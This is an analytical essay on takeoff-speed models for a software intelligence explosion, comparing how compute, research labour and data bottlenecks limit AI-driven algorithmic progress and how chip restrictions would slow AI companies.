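In Davidson's example, AI takes four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence if there is no data problem. If a data problem makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

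The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion can hold even if the handicap differs somewhat between steps. Acceleration continues as long as the handicap grows more slowly from step to step than the underlying work speeds up. The next table compares an equal handicap, which multiplies every step by 1.5, with a growing one, which starts at 1.5 and rises by a third each time.

| Months per step | First step | Second step | Third step |
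|---|---|---|---|
| Strong acceleration, no handicap | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Strong acceleration, growing handicap | 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Weak acceleration, no handicap | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Weak acceleration, equal handicap | 6 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Weak acceleration, growing handicap | 6 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

A quickly growing handicap makes little difference if each step would otherwise be four times as fast as the last, but it turns acceleration into deceleration if each step would otherwise be only 10% shorter. In the feedback loop, a constant handicap lowers the flow of improvements without changing how strongly that flow responds to the stock of know-how, while a growing handicap weakens the response. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, so there may be little margin for weakening it.

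The handicap is likely to grow at first. When AI systems are just above the human-quality ceiling, human experts can still check much of their output and set them useful problems, but they will be less able to do so as the systems improve. Human writing will also gradually become less useful. The first new method may be similar enough to the Transformer for existing tutorials to help, but a later one may build on several methods that no person has written about.

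Davidson's claim becomes much more plausible once human data has lost nearly all its value, because there is little left to lose. AI systems that learn from fewer examples would then also reduce the handicap over time. The claim is therefore weakest early in a software intelligence explosion, when acceleration may also be weakest. A reader of Forethought's newsletter made the related objection that good research judgement about constantly changing methods may itself require learning from few examples. In that case, acceleration might not begin until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people.

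Davidson also considers the opposite possibility, that progress would accelerate more than the past trend suggests. If improving data gets steadily harder as it approaches the ceiling, a growing drag has already been slowing progress, and that drag would stop growing once AI systems had passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, since extracting existing skill and creating new skill are different kinds of work.

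Developers already have some relevant evidence. In several fields they now buy data from leading experts, so they must be close to the ceiling there. If progress in those fields has kept up with progress elsewhere, the effect is probably small. This comparison would be more informative than arguing about the shape of the handicap, but it would reveal little about the paradigm tax, because AI systems have not yet replaced the methods their training data describes.

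### Algorithms that work better at large scale

The usual measure of algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. On that basis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed innovations from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two in compute, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. Moving from an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to a modern Transformer saved a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate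 gains.

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained models of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, and they estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. A better split between parameters and data also mattered more at large scale. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a rule that called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data when the compute budget grew tenfold. This imbalance wastes little compute in small runs but a lot in large ones.

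Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs of the time. The latest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives lower figures.

| Scale of training | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | About 20-fold | About 1.3-fold |
| 2023 frontier (about 10^22 operations) | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

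Scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the frontier gain, measured in logarithms, so a developer can appear to make algorithmic progress without discovering anything. If a company trains the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, the model's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not rise relative to an ordinary Transformer.

The frontier figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a 2023 frontier run used tens of thousands of times as much compute. If the difference between the slopes of the two designs is 25% smaller or larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers also know much less about training large LSTMs well than about training large transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

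Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than this. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale, still rising with compute. However, Gundlach and colleagues leave gains from better data out of their total, and Patel and Han found that these were large in small runs. Including them would probably reduce the measured difference between small and large scale.

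No comparable measurement exists for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Tillman suspects that it also depends on scale. In this kind of training, a model learns from its successes, so a model too weak to ever succeed learns nothing.

### When better algorithms stop helping

If algorithms need scale, training compute could become a bottleneck even for a company with unlimited research labour. In the usual model, capability is C = A·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

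C = min(A, T)·T

In this model, algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. The table shows how much capability rises in each arm of a factorial addition experiment.

| Change | Usual model | Extreme model, A = 50 and T = 100 | Extreme model, A = 100 and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubled | 2 times | 2 times | No change |
| T doubled | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Both doubled | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |

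When algorithms lag behind compute, the two models give identical results, and capability is co-limited in both. Once A reaches T in the extreme model, better algorithms no longer increase capability, which stays at T² (10,000 when T = 100) until compute grows.

A company that has always had more than enough compute for its algorithms could not tell from its own history which model applied. It would find out only when its training compute stopped growing, which is what a software intelligence explosion assumes. The true relationship is probably less extreme, because Gundlach and colleagues still found a 20-fold gain at a fixed small scale.

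An algorithm that helps only in large training runs may look unimpressive in a small test, so a team with little compute might discard it. This is another reason to doubt that small experiments can fully replace large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because growing compute made those methods worth finding. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past gains at small scale would then understate what a determined search could achieve.

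The slow progress at small scale counts somewhat against this, because many researchers have had only small budgets for the past decade and good reason to use them well. But the companies with the most money and staff were looking elsewhere, so nobody knows what a well-funded search would have found.

In one experiment, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents at that time could evidently find the easy gains but struggled to go further. The agents' results came from a single run, though, and newer agents may do better. Repeating the test with each new generation would show whether AI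 systems can keep improving small training runs when they have no larger ones to work with.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect accelerations that later stall, because AI systems will probably speed up some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training involves two processes whose compute costs add up, and let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiency of each. Overall efficiency A is then

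1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose also that AI systems can improve only the second process. At the start, it accounts for 90 of every 100 units of cost, so improving it helps a lot. As the second process gets cheaper, the first makes up a growing share of the remaining cost.

Whether overall progress accelerates depends on s, the second process's share of the cost. With some invented numbers for the rest of the loop, its strength is

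0.5 + 3s − (1 − s)

The 0.5 is the direct effect of past improvements to the second process on the search for new ones. The term 3s is the effect through AI capability. A 1% gain in the second process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by s%, and each 1% gain in overall efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by 3%. The final term reflects that the second process matters less as its share of the cost shrinks. Progress accelerates as long as the total is above 1.

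| Improvement in the second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Share of cost, s | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 90% | 3.1 |
| 9-fold | 20 | 5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 27-fold | 13.3 | 7.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 | 0% | −0.5 |

The loop starts at three times the strength needed for acceleration. Acceleration still ends once training is about 6 times as efficient as it was at the start, and efficiency can never rise more than tenfold. Someone who measured the loop's strength at the start and assumed it would stay constant would predict an explosion.

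A spurt can also end because a process is close to its natural limit. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they use 50% of the chip's theoretical speed, even perfect kernels can only double the speed. Suppose AI systems remove half of the remaining waste each month. Speed rises by 50% in the first month, 17% in the second and 7% in the third, even though the AI systems have not become worse at the work. Methods such as new network designs have no limit this close, and some have already improved efficiency many times over.

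AI may well help first with the parts that have the least room for improvement. An AI system can check within minutes whether a kernel runs faster, but testing a new network design may take a large training run. Data could be an exception. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. If so, AI systems could speed up one of the largest past sources of progress in training efficiency, though they would still have to show that a selection that works for small models also works for large ones.

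Companies could detect a growth spurt early by tracking the share of training costs that goes to the parts AI systems are improving quickly. If that share falls steadily while overall progress still looks fast, the acceleration is likely to fade unless AI systems start to improve the other parts too.

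## Working out takeoff speed under each model

A growth spurt and a lasting acceleration can look alike at the start. Which one occurs depends on how research effort responds when software improves but the stock of chips stays the same. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu give an equation for this response that can be used to compare the two models of limitation.

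### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. It improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

F is research effort, a CES function of experiment compute K and research labour L:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises in a year, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ = 1, the same effort yields the same percentage gain at any level of A. Below 1, ideas get harder to find. Above 1, they get easier.
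- λ allows for duplicated work and is at most 1. If λ = 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 52%.
- γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.

Now suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do. Research labour is then

L = H + A·K_inf/c

H is human labour, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency. A appears here because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu hold everything except A fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

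### When growth becomes explosive

As A rises, AI researchers soon far outnumber people, and L grows in proportion to A. The equation then simplifies to

dA/dt = constant × A^m

Here m is the strength of the feedback loop, so growth fades if m is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. In the second case, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. No real process could do that, so "explosive" means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it.

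The value of m depends on σ:

1. If σ is below 1 and K is fixed, F approaches a ceiling however large L becomes. Research effort is eventually constant, so m = φ.
2. If σ equals 1, F is the Cobb–Douglas form K^γ · L^(1 − γ). Raising it to the power λ and putting A in place of L gives m = φ + (1 − γ)λ.
3. If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for compute, and F eventually grows in proportion to L. That gives m = φ + λ.

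Growth is explosive in each case if m is above 1. We can see how much σ matters by using the median assumptions from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a forecast by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. In this notation, they are φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth | m | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
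|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.75 | 19% longer |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 1.05 | 3% shorter |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.35 | 22% shorter |

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. If φ is at most 1, a software intelligence explosion requires σ to be at least 1 under their equation.

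The value σ = 1 should not be treated as a sharp threshold, because the conditions describe what happens as A grows without limit, and a company with σ = 0.99 would behave almost exactly like one with σ = 1 over any period that matters.

The other reason is that K may not stay fixed. Davidson has argued that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability. If research needs experiments of that kind, K grows in proportion to A, as L does. F doubles whenever both of its inputs double, whatever the value of σ, so m = φ + λ even under the law of the minimum. With Forethought's numbers, m is 1.35 instead of 0.75.

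If research needs near-frontier experiments, the gain disappears. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier training run by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends at least as much on how large a useful experiment has to be as on how well labour substitutes for compute.

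### The ceiling on speed

For σ below 1, the practical question is how high the ceiling is. Measure both inputs relative to today, so that K = L = 1 and F = 1. If L now grows without limit while K stays at 1, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero because ρ is negative. What remains is

maximum speed = γ^(1/ρ)

With these units, γ is also today's elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, which measures how strongly compute limits research now. If the company spends its money efficiently, γ equals compute's share of research spending. The table gives the maximum speed of research as a multiple of today's speed.

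| Compute's share, γ | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 56 | 3,125 | About 10 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Compute's share matters as much as ρ, though debates about compute bottlenecks usually concentrate on ρ. At ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour speeds up research 56-fold in a company where compute has a share of 0.2, but by less than a third where it has a share of 0.9. Davidson assumes a share of one half. Ho and Whitfill estimated two thirds from OpenAI's budget, which lowers the maximum speedup from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 1,024 to 58 at ρ = −0.1.

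Duplicated work can lower the ceiling further. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the speed of progress is F^λ, so a ceiling of 32 becomes 8 when λ = 0.6. If duplication affects only labour, the ceiling stays the same but takes longer to reach.

In Forethought's earlier note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson starts with a plausible ceiling on the speed-up and infers ρ from it. He imagines giving an AI company trillions of superintelligent researchers today but no more chips. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. Davidson finds it implausible that this would speed up progress by less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than 30-fold. With a share of one half, a ceiling of 30 corresponds to ρ = −0.2, or σ = 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range for σ.

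That lower end is only as reliable as the guess about the ceiling, which comes from thinking through the options and talking to AI researchers. It also depends on compute's share. If that share is two thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires ρ to be about −0.12. Someone who accepts the larger share has to believe either that labour substitutes for compute more easily than Davidson says or that the ceiling is lower. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and considers that option worth exploring.

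Davidson also mentions a limiting case, probably due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which infinitely many AI researchers work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so need no experiments. In principle, then, labour can replace compute. But AI researchers run on chips, and doing the arithmetic directly on a chip takes far less compute than having an AI system think through it, so the case doesn't apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips.

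A ceiling can slow research long before research reaches it. With equal shares and ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 10-fold, compared with 32-fold under Cobb–Douglas. A hundred-thousandfold increase raises it 20-fold, compared with 316-fold. Davidson takes such curves as a sign that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. That seems right, since a tenfold speed-up is still enormous, but with a thousandfold increase in labour, limited compute has already removed two thirds of the gain expected under Cobb–Douglas.

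### The path each structure implies

The ceiling limits research effort at any one time. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress can slow even while effort rises. The next table combines the two effects, again using Forethought's median numbers. It assumes that AI systems have just taken over research, that labour and compute start in balance, and that labour then grows in step with A. Each entry is A's percentage growth rate relative to its initial growth rate.

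| Structure | After A has grown 10-fold | 1,000-fold | A million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is the single bottleneck (σ = 0) | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Co-limitation, ρ = −0.4 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Co-limitation, ρ = −0.2 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 1.4 | 5.8 | 64 |
| Experiments grow with A, any σ | 2.2 | 11 | 126 |

If there is one fixed bottleneck, extra labour adds nothing, so research effort stays constant. Algorithms still improve, but each doubling takes longer than the last because ideas get harder to find. If they didn't, the company's algorithms would keep improving at their old pace indefinitely.

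Under co-limitation between complements, progress at first keeps its speed or accelerates slightly, because extra labour still helps. As labour becomes plentiful, its elasticity falls and growth gradually slows. With ρ = −0.2, co-limitation is hard to distinguish from Cobb–Douglas up to a tenfold improvement, but at a millionfold improvement the two differ by a factor of almost ten.

*Bottlenecks that follow one another.* Suppose compute holds research back until someone finds a way to learn from much smaller experiments. Progress then speeds up until data or human checking runs short. This pattern of spurts and stalls, averaged over several years, could look like the smooth progress of a co-limited company, just as a lake can look co-limited when each of the algae in it has a single bottleneck.

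Growth speeds up in the last three rows, where the inputs can substitute for each other or the scarce input also grows, but only slightly under Cobb–Douglas. Meeting the condition for explosive growth therefore does not guarantee a fast takeoff.

The scarce input can also grow because the company buys more of it. If compute is the only bottleneck and its supply grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of compute, or 2.4 times with the numbers above. That rate can rise only if the growth rate of compute rises too, which could happen if better AI earns more money to spend on chips. Spending can therefore sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding the economic loops to the core feedback loop and asking whether the total is above 1. They expect the economic loops to be slower, and local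 opposition and power shortages, which have little to do with AI research, can delay data centres.

### Efficiency as against capability

Karthik Tadepalli reaches a different condition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by separating two ways AI systems improve. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, with people doing the rest. *Efficiency* is how much research AI systems produce per unit of inference compute on the tasks they can do. The main calculation uses a σ of 0.61 between tasks.

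In Whitfill and Wu's equation, a σ that low would rule out an explosion unless φ were above 1. It doesn't here, because the bottleneck shrinks. Each improvement in capability moves some tasks from people to AI systems, which raises the ceiling that human labour places on research. An explosion then requires two things:

- Each doubling of cumulative research has to at least double efficiency, or there are too few AI researchers to do the work.
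- Each doubling of cumulative research also has to at least double the ceiling set by human-only tasks, or people become the bottleneck.

The return is the number of doublings in each case. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines growth, so the law of the minimum applies to growth rates even though the tasks combine smoothly.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the annual logarithmic growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year), by that of research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The capability return is 3.45, mainly because the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months. On these estimates, efficiency is a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do.

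When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and the return on efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80%. As Tadepalli stresses, the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Those ranges are wide. The four estimates of efficiency growth behind the 0.92 run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and the lowest would put the return at 0.1.

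The model also leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show whether experiments would stop an explosion. It does not cover fully automated research or AI systems with better research judgement than any person, either. Its results are best read as one more obstacle to an explosion, in addition to those in Whitfill and Wu's equation.

### Delay between one generation and the next

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes for an improvement to return as a better AI researcher. Developers have to test the improvement, train a new model with it and put that model to work. Writing h for what Burtsev calls frontier hardness, the strength of the loop is

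R = χ · a/h

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. This condition is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues give.

Delay does not change whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the gains can compound. However much compute and labour the company has, a small lead can grow no faster than

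ln R/τ

where τ is the delay in years. If R = 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the lead takes at least ten months to double. More chips would not shorten that unless they also shortened the cycle. A company could therefore cross into self-amplifying growth without anyone noticing at first, and a company that is merely spending a lot could look as if it had crossed when it hadn't.

Burtsev also assumes that each research paradigm has a limit and that progress becomes very hard near it. R then falls below 1 again, and the acceleration ends until a new paradigm opens up more room. Progress therefore comes in spurts and stalls even if the same input stays scarce.

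In Burtsev's simulations, going from a threshold for general human-level AI to one for superintelligence takes 72 years without any feedback. It takes 53 years with weak feedback, where R never reaches 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback tried. No data constrain the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev presents the simulations as illustrations. Still, they show that feedback too weak to sustain itself can shorten takeoff by 19 years.

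The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gains 0.4 from what the other publishes or sells. The loop across both has an R of 1.1, so progress amplifies itself across the industry, although it wouldn't within either company alone.

### The calculation behind the 15% threshold

The models so far ask what would happen once AI systems do most or all research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the loop is strong enough already. They need no estimate of σ for this, because they use only the elasticities that hold at the moment. Three steps take a 1% increase in research effort around the loop:

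1. *From effort to algorithms.* Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while staff and chips have also roughly tripled. So 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency (ln 3/ln 3 = 1).
2. *From algorithms to capability.* Models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, rises by a factor of 2.7. A 1% gain in efficiency is therefore worth 0.065 points.
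3. *From capability back to effort.* The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least another 1%. That works out at 1/0.065, or about 15% for each full point.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which, spread over 16 points, is a gain of about 9% a point so far ((ln 4)/16). A 1% increase in effort thus leads to a further increase of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3% including the original 1%. A loop of this strength more than doubles the eventual effect of any outside improvement, but it can't keep accelerating on its own.

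All three steps are uncertain enough to change the answer. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Threshold per point | Gain per point | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency rose 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| Research effort grew 5-fold a year | 23% | 9% | No |
| Labour has an elasticity of only one third | 15% | 3% | No |
| Half of the speed-up came in the last 4 points | 15% | 17% recently | Yes |

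The tenfold figure is a published estimate for all of AI development, including the later stages of training, while the threefold figure covers only the first stage. Research effort may have grown more than threefold because companies now run so many coding agents. The elasticity of one third matters because the engineers reported speedups on their own tasks, and labour is only part of research.

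The last row is invented, but it illustrates the most important weakness, which is that an average over 16 points can be a poor estimate of the latest one. If the early models helped very little and the recent ones helped a great deal, the loop could already be near the threshold while the average remained well below it.

Step 2 also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does. If some algorithms help only in larger training runs, the threshold for a company with a fixed stock of chips is above 15%. The estimate gives reasonable grounds to doubt that progress was self-sustaining by mid-2026, but it is a poor guide to when that might change.

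Passing the threshold might not speed up AI progress in general, either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI systems could improve rapidly at well-defined optimisation, mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but much more slowly at work that needs data from outside the computer.

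### What the forecasts assume

Davidson and Houlden expect that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but is unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten. They start from the day a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that compute stays fixed, people never pause the work to check it, and σ equals 1. At the recent rate, three years of progress means a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

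The forecast depends heavily on the size of the first jump, estimated at 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. The forecast's simple economic model gives about 15. It counts a 900-fold increase in labour as about 230-fold, after allowing for duplicated work. With equal shares, the same 230-fold increase would speed up software progress by a factor of 7.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 4.3 at ρ = −0.4.

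That difference determines whether software alone can deliver three years of progress in one. Forethought assumes that software has produced half of recent progress, so software would have to advance at six times its usual pace. At ρ = −0.4 with equal shares, the ceiling is 5.7, so no number of AI researchers could reach that pace unless they also made each unit of compute go further. At ρ = −0.2 they could, provided that progress doesn't slow down much during the year. The chosen median of 8 is close to the ρ = −0.2 figure, so the forecast allows for some compute limits in the first jump.

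After the jump, progress speeds up only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of quality. They start with 1.4, from data on image recognition. They double it because better software also makes AI researchers smarter, then raise it to 4 to include gains from the later stages of training. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger machines to find new methods for, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen as a field matures. If any one of these factors were about a sixth lower, the median would fall below 1 and progress would slow after the jump. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes.

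Davidson's earlier estimate, in Forethought's note, addresses the compute objection more directly. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. That is about five years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold a year, which falls between the two targets in the later forecast. The range is wide largely because it is unclear whether ρ is nearer to 0 or well below −0.2.

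The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats experiment compute as a tighter constraint. Once AI systems can replace an AI company's whole coding staff, further improvements in coding help less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them, can still drive a fast takeoff because it raises the limit that compute sets on progress.

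Research taste alone can sustain an acceleration only if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. It does so in 38% of the simulations, but not in the median case, where each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. The data behind the estimated rate of improvement in taste show how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures, and that pace may not apply to research taste.

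The model lets the supply of compute keep growing, unlike Forethought's forecasts. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. In some of the other simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI systems reach superintelligence only after the company obtains more chips.

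Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. The larger adjustment accounts for the possibility, which the model omits, that AI systems also speed up chip design and production. Lifland adds that companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

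## Choosing where to intervene

A government that restricts chips may slow AI companies less than it expects if those with abundant AI labour can turn to research that needs fewer experiments. How much the restriction slows them depends on which inputs limit progress and how easily companies can replace the one they lose.

### What a cut does under each model

Under the law of the minimum, cutting the scarcest input slows research in proportion, so a company left with a tenth of that input works at a tenth of its old pace. Cutting an input that is in surplus has no effect until the surplus is gone. Under co-limitation, every cut slows research somewhat, and cuts to two inputs compound. If inputs are good substitutes, developers can work around a limit on only one.

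The table applies an equal-weight CES function to a team that uses compute and labour. The team starts in balance in every row except the second.

| Structure | Compute raised tenfold | Compute cut tenfold | Compute and labour both cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule, inputs in balance | No gain | 10 times slower | 10 times slower |
| Minimum rule, five times as much compute as needed | No gain | 2 times slower | 10 times slower |
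| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 5.5 times slower | 10 times slower |
| σ = 0.71 | 2.4 times faster | 4.1 times slower | 10 times slower |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 times faster | 3.2 times slower | 10 times slower |
| σ = 2.58 | 4.6 times faster | 2.2 times slower | 10 times slower |

Cutting compute and labour together has the same effect in every row, but the amount the labour cut adds varies. Under the minimum rule, it adds nothing for a balanced team, because the compute cut alone produces the full effect. With σ = 2.58, it adds more than the compute cut did. A regulator who doesn't know σ can therefore predict the effect of a joint cut much better than the effect of a cut to one input.

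### Why gains from adding an input don't show the cost of losing it

In the first two rows, extra compute does not help either team, so an addition experiment would give the same result for both. But a tenfold cut in compute slows the first team tenfold and the second only twofold, and halving compute would halve the first team's pace without affecting the second's. An addition experiment can show that an input is not limiting now, but not how large the surplus is.

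In the smooth forms too, when σ is below 1, cutting an input slows work more than increasing it by the same factor speeds work up, as with Greenblatt's slow company. If ten times the compute made a team 1.8 times as fast, assuming that a tenfold cut would slow it by the same factor of 1.8 would underestimate the slowdown threefold. For good substitutes, the same assumption would overestimate the slowdown.

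The effect of losing chips can also change over time. A company that loses chips keeps the models it has trained and the algorithms it has found. Lakes similarly keep old phosphorus in their sediment, which is one reason ecologists still disagree about controlling phosphorus alone. Developers may slow down a lot in the first months, then recover some speed once they learn to use smaller experiments. But some research may have a minimum scale, and a company without enough chips for a single near-frontier experiment couldn't replace it with a smaller one.

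The most useful evidence would come from cases where an input to AI research was actually cut. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. If the company published what its researchers achieved during the pause and how they used the freed chips, outsiders could learn how removing an input affects progress, which growth data cannot show.

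### How much a compute cut would slow research

Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a company with the same human staff but a fifth of its compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. Greenblatt assumes a Cobb–Douglas production function with an exponent of one half on compute, which gives a slowdown by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. With an exponent of 0.43, which Greenblatt derives from survey figures used for the AI 2027 forecast, the factor is 2.0.

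If AI systems do all the research, Greenblatt expects the same cut to slow it about 3.5 times:

1. The company can run a fifth as many experiments, which slows progress by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2, as before.
2. It can also run only a fifth as many AI researchers, though each one is as fast and as good as before. Because extra parallel workers partly duplicate each other's work, losing four fifths of them does less harm than making all of them five times slower. Greenblatt gives their number an exponent of 0.25, for a further slowdown of 1.5.
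3. Multiplying the two gives 3.3. Greenblatt rounds this up, because experiments may matter more once research is fully automated and a shortage of chips might also make each AI researcher slower.

Under the minimum rule, a company whose only bottleneck was experiment compute would slow down fivefold in both cases. A company short only of human researchers would not slow down until it had used up its spare chips. Automation largely removes that protection, because AI researchers run on chips too. A cut in compute then reduces both research inputs, although the company can soften the effect by moving chips to whichever input is scarcer.

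An analysis using the AI Futures Model, a takeoff model that Eli Lifland helped develop, examines a larger cut that includes final training runs. It compares two companies that have just reached the same capability milestone. One company's inputs stay fixed at that level. The other's compute for experiments, AI researchers and training is cut tenfold and then stays fixed. The second company takes a median of about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

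The analysis treats compute as a flow, like water running into a tank, and capability as the stock that has built up. Suppose a company has accumulated 100 units of effective training compute and adds 100 more each year. After a tenfold cut it adds only 10 a year, so growth drops from 100% to 10%, but it still has its 100 units. Two simpler calculations get this wrong:

- Cutting the stock tenfold would leave the company with 10 units, as if it had to throw away its best model. That exaggerates the slowdown.
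- Leaving the stock alone and multiplying all of it by each software improvement would turn 100 units into 200 whenever software efficiency doubled, even if the company did no further training. That understates the slowdown, because a new algorithm improves only the training that uses it.

In the example, doubling software efficiency after the cut raises the yearly addition from 10 units to 20, so growth recovers part of what it lost. Once it has settled, the slowdown N is roughly

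N = f^(1/(1 + β)) · 10^(β/(1 + β))

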